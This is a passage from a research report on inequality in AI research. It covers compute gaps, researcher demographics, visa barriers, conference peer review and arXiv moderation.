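An earlier and larger survey had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered researchers in natural language processing, including some at companies. Sixty-two per cent had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 57 per cent had been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing. Fifteen people, under 7 per cent of the respondents, had about 86 per cent of all the GPUs. Researchers at small companies reported some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running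 their experiments, presumably because they had chosen work that fitted their machines. A count of GPUs does not show how many other respondents had also adapted their work and no longer noticed.

Both surveys are old for this field, but Allen and Taufer still used the 2024 one as their evidence in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026). They also report that training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months. If that rate held between the survey and their article, a university group would have needed about 70 times as much compute by the end to keep its place relative to those models.

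### Rich and poor departments

Allen and Taufer focus mainly on the gap between universities, reporting on a survey of 57 American computing departments that grant PhDs. Median research spending rose by about half between 2020 and 2025. In the most recent year, however, spending at the 90th percentile rose 60 per cent, from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely moved.

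With 57 departments, the 90th percentile is roughly the sixth from the top, so a few very large grants could account for much of the jump. The figures also cover all of computing and are not adjusted for inflation, which makes the departments at the bottom look slightly better off than they are, because a flat budget shrinks in real terms. The survey does not cover colleges that do not grant PhDs. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues taught at an American liberal arts college whose entire computing facility was a desktop with four GPUs.

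Research grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) kept its total funding steady in the 2025 financial year but made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Allen and Taufer think that money is moving towards fewer, larger projects and the universities best equipped to run them. That is plausible, but the NSF figures cover every science it supports and do not show who won the grants.

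Allen and Taufer have stronger evidence of a regional gap. They compared 146 universities in the top American category for research activity. Some are in states that qualify for an NSF programme because they have historically won little research money. The median university in those states spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. The gap is this wide even though the comparison leaves out the weakest institutions.

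The gap may sustain itself. A well-funded university can employ people to prepare proposals, give its professors time away from teaching and promise to cover part of the costs, which all help it win the next grant. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks away. A professor with a heavy teaching load and no existing partners would have struggled to apply in time, though nobody had excluded them. Allen and Taufer present this cycle as a concern for others to test, and much of their evidence comes from their own experience.

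### Where the researchers went

Universities have also lost researchers to companies. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about 12 a year, but each would have trained more students had they stayed.

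The flow may have reversed since then. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford's report, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, with the new graduates going into academia. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the summary covers the finding in one line and doesn't give the percentage who went into academia or industry. The academic jobs might also include temporary research posts at universities.

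Companies attract researchers with pay, computing power and private data, and the employment figures do not show which of these mattered most. Gatekeeping has helped cause the move if researchers leave universities because a company job is the only way to work on a frontier model. Universities would lose researchers who leave for higher pay even if every company published everything.

### Between countries

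Inequality is greater between countries than between American universities. In April 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth, according to an estimate quoted in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). Notable AI models are similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of those from 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and no more than two to any other country.

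A country's share of supercomputing is a poor guide to what its scientists can use. Companies own much of the American total, and a professor in California has no more right to use those machines than a professor in Kenya does. Public policy can matter more than size. A Swiss researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues about a national project that would give the country's universities 10,000 advanced GPUs, while a researcher in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East.

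China does better in published research than in computing power. Stanford HAI credits it with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. Papers with authors in both countries count for both. The field has become less American but not much more widely shared. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.8 per cent of AI publications in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean 1.2 per cent. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because more than a third of the publications had no identifiable country.

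Bianchini and colleagues also used more than five million AI publications to measure inequality between countries in AI research. This inequality rose sharply in the past decade, while inequality in research overall stayed about the same or fell slightly. The growing concentration therefore seems to have causes specific to AI.

### Research that needs little compute

A researcher without a supercomputer can still do influential work. Stanford HAI found that academics wrote 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies about 11 per cent. Academia also produced more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024. The number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

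The fall is partly due to the way papers are counted, because those that companies wrote with universities go into a separate category. Google alone had authors on seven of the 100 papers in 2024, some of which must have been in that category. Companies may also have stopped publishing their best work, in which case universities are ahead without having to compete with it. Still, most of the papers that AI researchers cited came from people who could not have trained a frontier model.

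Most AI research probably does not need very large machines. Bianchini and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using high-performance computing. Their search missed around a third of the papers that had used it, and it would not catch companies that trained models on their own machines without mentioning them, but even several times that share would be a small minority. However, after adjusting for authors' affiliations and earlier citations, they estimated that a paper using both AI and high-performance computing had a 16 per cent chance of introducing a term that later papers took up, compared with about 5 per cent for a paper using neither. They acknowledge that this difference may arise because better scientists get more computing time.

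Academics can also do more with their hardware than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues tested ways to train existing models on the machines that universities have. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. From timings of short runs, they estimated that four GPUs of the same general class could train it in 18 days with better settings. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four GPUs 170 days, which is too long for most doctoral students. The full GPT-2 of 2019, which OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to release, had 1.5 billion weights. In 2024, an academic with typical equipment could train a model a little smaller than that.

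Ideas from universities can also take decades to prove useful. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025 for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Taufer and colleagues trace that work back to the 1990s, note that government research grants supported Barto, and describe the technique as central to all of today's major AI systems. Ahmed and Wahed are less hopeful about newer ideas. They argue that researchers once competed mainly on the quality of their algorithms, but that more compute can now make one idea look better than another, so researchers without it have trouble proving that their ideas are good.

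### Concentration without restriction

High costs alone could have produced most of this inequality. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes cumulative advantage without a gatekeeper, in which better models attract customers, whose spending pays for the next generation of computers. The paper reviews other people's evidence and does not test this mechanism, but the mechanism requires only a large fixed cost and a market.

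The timing also suggests that cost was a cause. The universities in Ahmed and Wahed's study had been diverging since 2012, and the data end in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Lower-ranked universities lost ground in years when they could read nearly all of the field's research free online, so secret frontier methods can explain very little of the divergence. Other gatekeeping may have contributed, since companies kept some datasets private and conference reviewers may have preferred familiar institutions. After 2019 the causes are harder to separate, because models became more expensive and companies became more secretive at the same time.

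Cost can also lead to gatekeeping. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and found that about 81 per cent of purely academic teams had published their code. They estimate that the rate for purely corporate teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but if it is representative, the field will become more closed as expensive work moves from universities to companies, even if no company changes its policy.

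The history of BERT suggests that access to a model can matter a great deal to people who lack compute. Google released this language model, including its weights, in 2018, when many universities could not easily have trained one like it. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. Some of those papers came from companies, and the compute divide was as wide as before, but anyone with a few GPUs could build on training that Google had already paid for.

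## Who is under-represented in AI research, and do its entry gates explain it?

Free models such as BERT help people who are already researchers. Few of these researchers are women almost everywhere, few in the United States are Black or Hispanic, and few come from Africa or Latin America. One way to test whether a gate is responsible is to compare a group's share of applicants with its share of those who get through. If women make up a quarter of both the applicants for doctoral places and the people admitted, admissions are probably not the main reason there are so few women. But this comparison misses people who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

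### Counting researchers

Women made up between 17.5 per cent (Japan) and 32.3 per cent (Saudi Arabia) of AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries for which Stanford HAI has 2025 gender figures. Their share was about 28 per cent in the United States, which had some 220,000 AI authors and inventors in total. In almost every country the share had barely changed since 2010, although the field grew.

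The data cover 21 countries, excluding China and all of Africa, and Brazil is the only Latin American country included. Brazil had about 11,100 authors and inventors, or roughly five per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 per cent of the world's people but accounts for less than 1 per cent of AI publications.

Ethnicity is harder to compare between countries, because a minority in one may be the majority in another. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers North American departments that grant doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. AI is the most common speciality among their new doctorates, but the demographic figures are for computing as a whole. The table draws on three parts of the survey, *Doctoral Programs*, *Faculty Growth & Attrition* and *Faculty Demographics*. It shows women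 as a share of everyone whose gender is known, and Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people as a share of domestic students or staff whose race or ethnicity is known, which excludes everyone from abroad.

| Stage, 2025 | Women | Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for computing doctorates | 23.8% of 40,453 | 12.6% of 6,978 |
| Offers of places | 26.4% of 5,187 | 13.8% of 1,124 |
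| New computer science doctoral students | 24.0% of 2,472 | 12.9% of 652 |
| All computer science doctoral students | 25.0% of 15,399 | 12.6% of 4,196 |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 23.6% of 1,757 | 7.6% of 537 |
| New assistant professors | 25.8% of 229 | 5.6% of 126 |
| All assistant professors | 28.3% of 1,497 | 6.3% of 940 |
| Full professors | 20.3% of 1,884 | 3.3% of 1,506 |

Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people make up about a third of the US population but are already scarce among applicants. Very few earn computer science doctorates. Fourteen of the domestic doctorates went to Black people, three of them women, and two went to Hispanic women.

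The rows are not perfectly comparable, because different departments answered different questions and someone who applied to ten departments probably counts ten times in the first row. Race or ethnicity is also missing for 44 per cent of domestic applications.

Companies hired nearly two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. LinkedIn figures reported by CIO Dive put women's share of AI roles about 10 percentage points below their share of other roles. Women's share of the workforce was also about five points lower at AI-focused companies than at other companies, and the gap was widest among leaders. These figures cover every kind of AI job, so women's share of research jobs could be higher or lower. They also compare AI with other work, not with the pool of people qualified for AI jobs, so they can't show that companies pass over qualified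 women.

### Before the doctorate

Most of the gender gap exists before anyone applies for a doctorate. Women earned nearly 60 per cent of all American degrees in 2024 but only 27 per cent of bachelor's degrees in the subjects Stanford HAI groups as AI software, which include computer programming and applied mathematics. Their share of PhDs in those subjects was higher, at 31 per cent. (It is higher than the 23.6 per cent in the table partly because the group includes subjects outside computer science.) The higher share of PhDs doesn't mean that women are more likely than men to continue, since 55 per cent of those PhD graduates came from abroad and many probably took their first degree outside America.

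Other countries have a similar gap. In the mostly rich countries for which the OECD collects data, women averaged 22 per cent of bachelor's graduates and 29 per cent of PhD graduates in computing and communications technology. In Brazil, women were 17 per cent of bachelor's graduates in the field and are about 20 per cent of AI authors and inventors. The OECD figures leave out India, China and much of Africa.

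School could be an earlier gate. In 2025 about 80 per cent of Black and Hispanic high school students in the United States had access to a basic computer science course, compared with 82 per cent of white students, 91 per cent of Asian students and 70 per cent of Native American students. A lack of courses could therefore explain part of the shortage of Native Americans but very little of the difference between Black and white students. However, only 6.1 per cent of students in the 42 states with data were enrolled in such a course, so enrolment could differ considerably between groups even where access is similar.

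### Admission and hiring

Doctoral admissions do not seem to shrink women's share. Women made 23.8 per cent of the applications and received 26.4 per cent of the offers. Most of the increase was among domestic applicants, where women made 24 per cent of applications and received 30 per cent of offers. Among international applicants, their share rose by only about one percentage point. The share of Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people also rose slightly, from 12.6 per cent of applications to 13.8 per cent of offers.

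That is evidence that admissions do not cause the shortage, but it is weaker evidence that they are fair. If the women who persist through a mostly male degree are stronger candidates than the average man, a fair process might give them more than 30 per cent of the offers. If they are no stronger, departments may be favouring them. A researcher would need the applicants' grades, references and research experience to tell which is the case.

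Women earned 23.6 per cent of computer science doctorates and got a similar share of new assistant professorships, 25.8 per cent. But there were only 229 hires of known gender, so a dozen different decisions would have moved women's share of the posts by five points. The numbers for Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people are too small to support a conclusion. They got seven of the 126 posts, and would have got nine or ten if their share had matched their share of doctorates.

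Cost may exclude people at this stage even if no committee rejects them. Only about 17 per cent of new assistant professors came straight from a PhD, while 38 per cent came from a recent postdoc, a temporary research job. The Computing Research Association calls the postdoc a key stepping stone to a permanent career. Extra years of temporary work are harder for someone with debts or children, but these figures do not show how many people gave up for that reason.

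### Who leaves

The sharpest drop in the table is among Black, Hispanic and Indigenous doctoral students, who are 12.6 per cent of those enrolled but only 7.6 per cent of those who graduated. If the shares had been equal, about 67 of them would have earned doctorates in 2025, but only 41 did. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A recent rise in diversity among new students does not explain why graduates are less diverse than enrolled students. If it did, new students would be noticeably more diverse than students as a whole, and they are not (12.9 against 12.6 per cent). Students from under-represented groups may be leaving before they finish, or taking longer. The data could also be misleading, because fewer departments reported degrees than enrolments and the race or residency of more than a fifth of the graduates is unknown. Following individual students from admission to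 graduation would show which explanation is right.

Women's share shows no such drop during the doctorate, but it falls from 28.3 per cent of assistant professors to 20.3 per cent of full professors. Women may be leaving before promotion, or today's full professors may simply have started when even fewer women did. The second explanation clearly accounts for part of the gap, since women's share of full professors rose from 16.1 per cent in 2020 to 20.1 per cent in 2025 among departments that answered the survey every year.

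In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked 295,089 professors in 107 fields at 368 PhD-granting US universities from 2011 to 2020. In nearly every field, the people who joined were more likely to be women than the people who left, largely because most professors of retirement age were men. Yet women's share of new hires did not change significantly in 100 of the 107 fields, and it fell in the other seven. Women's overall share was therefore rising because of hiring changes made before 2011, and it will stop rising unless hiring changes again. The study's *Author Correction* (2023) clarifies that "new hires" are people who earned their degree within four years of their first recorded faculty job, so the finding excludes those who took longer.

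Wapman and colleagues also cite evidence that women in science and engineering, though not in mathematics, leave academia in mid-career more often than men. Few people who leave computing departments now seem to go to companies. Of the departures that departments reported in 2025, 39 per cent were retirements, 38 per cent were moves to other academic institutions and 7.5 per cent were moves to industry.

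### Where professors earn their doctorates

Researchers have better evidence that hiring favours graduates of certain universities than that it selects by gender or race. In 2015 Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore published a study of where professors of computer science, business and history had earned their doctorates and where they now worked. The computer science data covered 5,032 professors at 205 American and Canadian institutions in 2011 and 2012. According to *Core–periphery structure in directed networks*, which reanalysed the data, 87 per cent of these professors had doctorates from the same 205 institutions, and a small number of institutions had trained a large percentage of them.

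The reanalysis looked for a core of universities that supply professors to the rest. Two families of methods found a pattern too strong to be chance, and the other methods did not. Computer science probably has such a core, but which universities belong to it depends on the method.

Wapman and colleagues extended this approach to the whole of American academia and found that 80 per cent of professors with American doctorates had earned them at about 20 per cent of universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) trained 13.8 per cent of these professors, more than all universities outside the United States combined. In each of eight broad areas, including mathematics and computing, 19 to 28 per cent of universities had trained 80 per cent of the professors.

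Wapman and colleagues found that university size did not explain why some universities train more professors than others, either in academia as a whole or in any of the eight areas. They also ranked universities by prestige, counting a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. In mathematics and computing, only 13 per cent of professors worked at a university that ranked above the one where they had trained. To test whether chance could produce such a steep hierarchy, they shuffled the hires at random while keeping the number of graduates each university placed and the number of professors it hired. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in every area and in 94 of the 107 fields.

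Professors who trained at universities that had produced few other professors were also nearly twice as likely to leave academia in a given year, so the inequality grew after hiring.

This does not prove the hiring is unfair. Famous departments may admit the most able students or train them better, in which case a committee that hired the best researchers would hire many of their graduates. Committees may also use a famous name as a shortcut. Wapman and colleagues say their data cannot separate these causes, and that "pedigree is not destiny" for any one person.

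In 82 of the 107 fields, men and women were about equally likely to move up or down the hierarchy, which limits how much it can explain about women's under-representation. In the other 25, women were less likely than men to move down and more likely to be hired by the university where they had trained. The data did not include race, so they can't show whether Black and Hispanic researchers lose out because fewer of them train at the favoured universities.

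Researchers who trained abroad face a clearer disadvantage. Eleven per cent of American professors had foreign doctorates, and 5.4 per cent of those came from universities in Africa or in the Americas outside Canada and the United States. That is about 0.6 per cent of all professors. People with doctorates from outside the United States, Canada and Britain also left at markedly higher rates in all eight areas. Some may have chosen to go home, and some may have had visa problems.

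### Visas and conferences

In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers planning to attend the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal. It refused more the following year, when the conference was in Vancouver. A visa refusal is unusually direct evidence of a gate, because the researcher wanted to come, the organisers wanted them there, and an official refused. The effect on their career is harder to measure. Someone who stays at home may still publish the paper and watch the talks online, but will probably meet fewer future colleagues and employers.

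Organisers can respond by moving the conference. ICLR, another leading AI conference, met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris, so a researcher who can't get an American visa may be able to get an Australian or French one. But all three cities are in rich countries, and most researchers from Africa or Latin America will still need a visa and a long flight. NeurIPS (2026) also announced events at all three sites for affinity groups, which are groups of researchers who share part of their identity, and awarded six grants, from 134 applications, for projects to broaden participation.

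Moving NeurIPS to another city doesn't help researchers whose institutions are under sanctions, because the foundation that runs it is under American jurisdiction and must obey some US sanctions wherever it holds the conference. In March 2026 the NeurIPS handbook barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions, but it linked to a search tool that covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Some researchers called for a boycott, and Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers. Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and corrected the link, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because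 of the time it takes to apply for an American visa.

Student visas probably matter more than conference visas, since they affect years of training rather than a week. According to the Computing Research Association, international applicants submitted 77 per cent of applications for computing doctorates and received 71 per cent of the offers. They made up about 70 per cent of new computer science doctoral students whose residency is known. Among departments that reported every year, international applications rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 per cent in 2025.

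The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of a 26 per cent fall in master's enrolment. For doctorates, which often depend on research grants, the shortage of new grants is an equally good explanation. The survey also groups all international students together, so a rise in students from China could hide a fall in students from Nigeria.

Established researchers are also moving to the United States less. The country's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, on Stanford HAI's twelve-month average. Tighter visa rules could have caused this, but so could fewer US jobs or better offers elsewhere.

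### Do researchers' backgrounds change what they study?

Many people who want a more diverse field expect its researchers to study different questions. Wapman and colleagues cite evidence that what academics study depends on their identities as well as their field. That evidence is correlational and covers academia generally, not AI in particular. Researchers may choose topics because of personal experience. But if women or minorities more often work in certain departments, or have less money for expensive experiments, their topics will differ even if their interests do not.

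A better test would use a natural experiment. If a new visa rule suddenly kept some nationalities out of certain AI laboratories, one could compare how research topics changed at those laboratories and at similar ones with few foreign staff. This test would still be imperfect because a laboratory that loses people also loses their skills, which could itself change what it studies.

Researchers' backgrounds may also matter less where they cannot choose their own questions. Company employees, for example, may have to work on what the company needs. Similarly, if Li is right that outsiders studied GPT-3's prompts because they had access to little else, a more diverse group with the same access might have studied prompts too.

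### Which gaps could a restriction widen?

The gender gap arises well before any restriction on frontier methods applies. Women submit about a quarter of doctoral applications, and would still do so if every AI company published all its research tomorrow. Much of the racial gap in the United States also exists by the time people apply to doctoral programs, and the further drop in representation before graduation happens inside universities.

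A restriction could still widen these gaps, depending on whom it lets through. If a company gave vetted access only to full professors in computing, women would be 20 per cent of the people with access, compared with 25 per cent if it admitted computer science doctoral students instead. Among domestic researchers, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people would be 3 per cent of those with access under the professors-only rule, compared with 13 per cent if access went to doctoral students.

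About two-thirds of computer science doctoral students at these universities come from abroad. A rule excluding all of them would slightly raise women's share of the remaining students, from 25 to about 27 per cent, because the share of women is higher among domestic students. It would also remove most of the group's national diversity.

Restrictions seem most likely to widen the gap between regions. Researchers in Africa and Latin America already face visa barriers, few local computers and employers that rarely hire from their universities, so published papers and downloadable models are often their easiest way into the field. The organisations listed as having early access to GPT-2 and to Anthropic's restricted models were all American, which suggests that restrictions also tend to follow national borders.

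## Do conferences and preprint servers favour insiders?

A researcher without a famous employer or a frontier model can still get noticed by publishing a good paper. AI researchers usually publish at a conference, as a preprint on arXiv, or both. Conference reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to accept, while arXiv's moderators decide only whether it belongs on a scientific website, so conferences and arXiv can exclude outsiders in different ways.

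### How a conference chooses papers

Authors upload a paper, without their names on it, to a website such as OpenReview. The organisers first reject submissions that break the rules, which is called desk rejection. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted their own papers to the same conference, say which submissions they would like to read, and software assigns each paper to three or four of them. The reviewers write comments and give scores, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends a decision, and the programme chairs who run the process make the final one. Journals often let authors revise and resubmit a paper, but conferences mostly just accept or reject it. Rejected authors try the next conference, usually some months later.

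This system now handles far more papers than it used to. NeurIPS received just under 9,500 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter. Organisers also have to look for references that AI models have invented. According to ICLR (2026), its programme chairs checked every suspicious reference by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, though authors could appeal.

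### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. After withdrawals, 166 papers had decisions from both committees.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
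| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. The second committee would have rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. If both had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so the reviewers did better than chance, but only modestly.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the 882 papers they both reviewed. Rerunning the reviewing would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the small improvement since then means little, but reviewing had not become noticeably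 more random. The paper also concludes that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Reviewers agree fairly well on the worst papers but poorly on those near the top, and a stricter conference has to make more of its decisions among the top papers.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 papers and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers, most of which were published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that the field should rely less on conference publications to judge individual researchers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, since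 acceptance at NeurIPS or an author's existing fame may also attract them.

### One paper or ten

This kind of randomness gives a good paper the same chance whether its author is a Stanford professor or an unknown student, so it is not bias. But it can do more damage to the student, who has fewer papers to submit.

Suppose that a good paper has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance at each conference, which is roughly what the two experiments suggest for papers that one committee has already accepted. A student who submits one such paper has a 50 per cent chance of no acceptances. A laboratory that submits ten has about a one in a thousand chance of no acceptances, and a 98 per cent chance of between two and eight. Both have the same expected acceptance rate, but only the laboratory's results are predictable enough to plan around.

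After three attempts, the student's chance of at least one success rises to 87.5 per cent. But three attempts can take more than a year, during which the student may have to apply for jobs, and someone else may publish the same idea. A professor with a permanent post has less to lose by waiting. If the job goes to the candidate whose paper was accepted, and the job comes with compute, a lucky decision can start the cumulative advantage that Merton described, without anyone having favoured that candidate.

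A rejection may also make the next one more likely. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked 133 inexperienced reviewers to assess papers and told a random subset that another conference had rejected the paper they were reviewing. Those reviewers gave scores about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale. Most conferences do not give reviewers this information, so the effect matters mainly where authors must disclose earlier rejections or where reviewers recognise a resubmitted paper.

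Chance in peer review can help outsiders too. If reviewers all agreed that papers with bigger experiments are better, small laboratories would lose every time. Disagreement among reviewers lets some of their papers through. Making reviewers more consistent would therefore reduce inequality only if the criteria they agreed on did not favour large laboratories.

### What happens when reviewers can see the names

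*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), by Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, reports the best-known experiment on reviewer bias. It took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of the 500 submissions went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Because both pairs read the same paper, a difference between their reviews should reflect what they knew about the authors.

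Reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by well-known authors and from prestigious institutions. The odds of a positive recommendation rose by a factor of 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. If a paper had a 25 per cent chance of a positive recommendation from a reviewer who did not know who wrote it, a famous author would raise that chance to about 35 per cent, a top university to about 34 per cent and a top company to about 41 per cent. Reviewers who could see the names also volunteered to review 22 per cent fewer papers, and were more likely to choose papers from top universities and companies.

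The experiment found no significant effect of gender. But when Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin pooled their result with those of earlier studies, the combined figures suggested a disadvantage for women. A modest effect can be easy to miss in data from a single conference with few female authors.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) criticises Tomkins and colleagues' statistics. Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the scores of reviewers who could not see the authors' names. Those scores are noisy, and if famous authors write better papers, the noise can make a fair reviewer look biased. Letting reviewers choose papers after seeing the names causes a similar problem, because the reviewers who saw names and those who did not may then differ in other ways. The criticism does not show that there was no bias, but it is a reason not to rely on the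 exact multipliers.

Evidence from ICLR points in the same direction. The conference began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, and Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2022) compared 5,027 submissions from before and after the change in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* Scores for the most prestigious authors fell, but many of their papers had been comfortably above the threshold, so the change made no significant difference to which papers were accepted. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because ICLR also grew quickly in those years and changed its scoring scale from ten points to four. The new scale seems to have reduced the advantage of prestige enough to affect acceptances.

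Hiding authors' names also works only if reviewers don't learn them some other way. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed reviewers at two 2021 conferences, including ICML, a large machine learning conference. More than a third admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. A preprint posted before the decision makes its authors easy to identify. This mainly helps famous authors, but unknown authors who wait for the decision before posting lose months of potential readers.

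During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Immediately afterwards, ICLR received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment. A junior reviewer who has criticised a powerful laboratory's paper has more to fear from such a leak than a senior reviewer does.

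The large AI conferences already hide names from reviewers, so the WSDM result mainly shows the advantage for insiders that this practice avoids. Some advantage may survive, because area chairs can sometimes see who wrote a paper. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found that ICLR's decisions favoured certain institutions even after controlling for paper quality, and that women received lower scores. But researchers have no measure of a paper's quality that is independent of both reviewers and readers, so this kind of analysis can't rule out that the favoured papers were better.

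### Demands for bigger experiments

Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can still see how much computing it used, and a result that needed thousands of chips is unlikely to have come from a small college. If reviewers expect experiments on that scale, they can exclude poorer groups without knowing who they are.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that conferences and preprint servers favour insiders. In this view, reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of seriousness, so a large model with an elaborate training process looks deeper than a small experiment that isolates one mechanism. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this the "complexity premium". Large laboratories can divide the work among many people and machines, with one team running the experiments and another proving theorems, while a small group with only an idea may never get it published.

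The proposed remedy is to judge a paper by its idea and by whether a suitable experiment can test a prediction that follows from it. One example is mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two images. The idea is that the model should then behave smoothly between its training examples, so its prediction should change gradually as one image fades into another. A researcher can test that on standard datasets without achieving a record score. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers not to reject papers mainly for lacking record scores, and not to demand large experiments when the contribution is conceptual.

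Reviewers do have a reason to ask for results on large models. Some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and a reader who wants to use a method needs to know whether it fails at scale. Anthropic found that its own agents' solution to a safety problem did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Diaz-Rodriguez would also accept approximate patterns with some exceptions. That is realistic about noisy systems, but it gives an author more room to call a mixed result a success.

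The paper is an argument and doesn't count how often this happens. ICML accepted it from a single author at a Canadian university, so reviewers are at least willing to hear the complaint. Many language researchers have been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing, which is consistent with the paper's argument, but they may have wanted those experiments for themselves rather than to satisfy reviewers. A better test is possible because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Someone could count how often reviewers ask for larger models or more comparisons, then check whether authors with little compute are less likely to meet those requests and more likely to be rejected as a result.

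### How a preprint reaches arXiv

Authors can still post a paper on arXiv if a conference rejects it. Newcomers to a subject category may need an endorsement from someone who already publishes in it. Software screens each submission, and a volunteer moderator then decides whether to accept it. Moderators look for work that is scientific, original and of interest to the field, and they can reject work that does not meet these criteria without giving detailed feedback. They do not check that the results are right.

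arXiv's moderators have little time to screen papers. About 300 experts volunteer as moderators, according to Physics Today (2026). Ralph Wijers, an astrophysicist who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told the magazine that he used to spend about 30 seconds on each paper because he could not spare more than half an hour a day. A moderator with 30 seconds has to rely heavily on how a paper looks, and Singh (2025) argues that polished presentation is a less reliable signal now that language models can produce it.

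Submissions to arXiv have grown very fast, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). September 2026 also brought almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Some of the growth must come from researchers who use AI to do good work faster, but arXiv thinks much of it does not, and has introduced a series of new rules mainly for that reason.

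### Reviews and position papers

arXiv's first rule came on 31 October 2025 and applied only to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) requires reviews of other people's research, and position papers arguing for a point of view, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before they are posted. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

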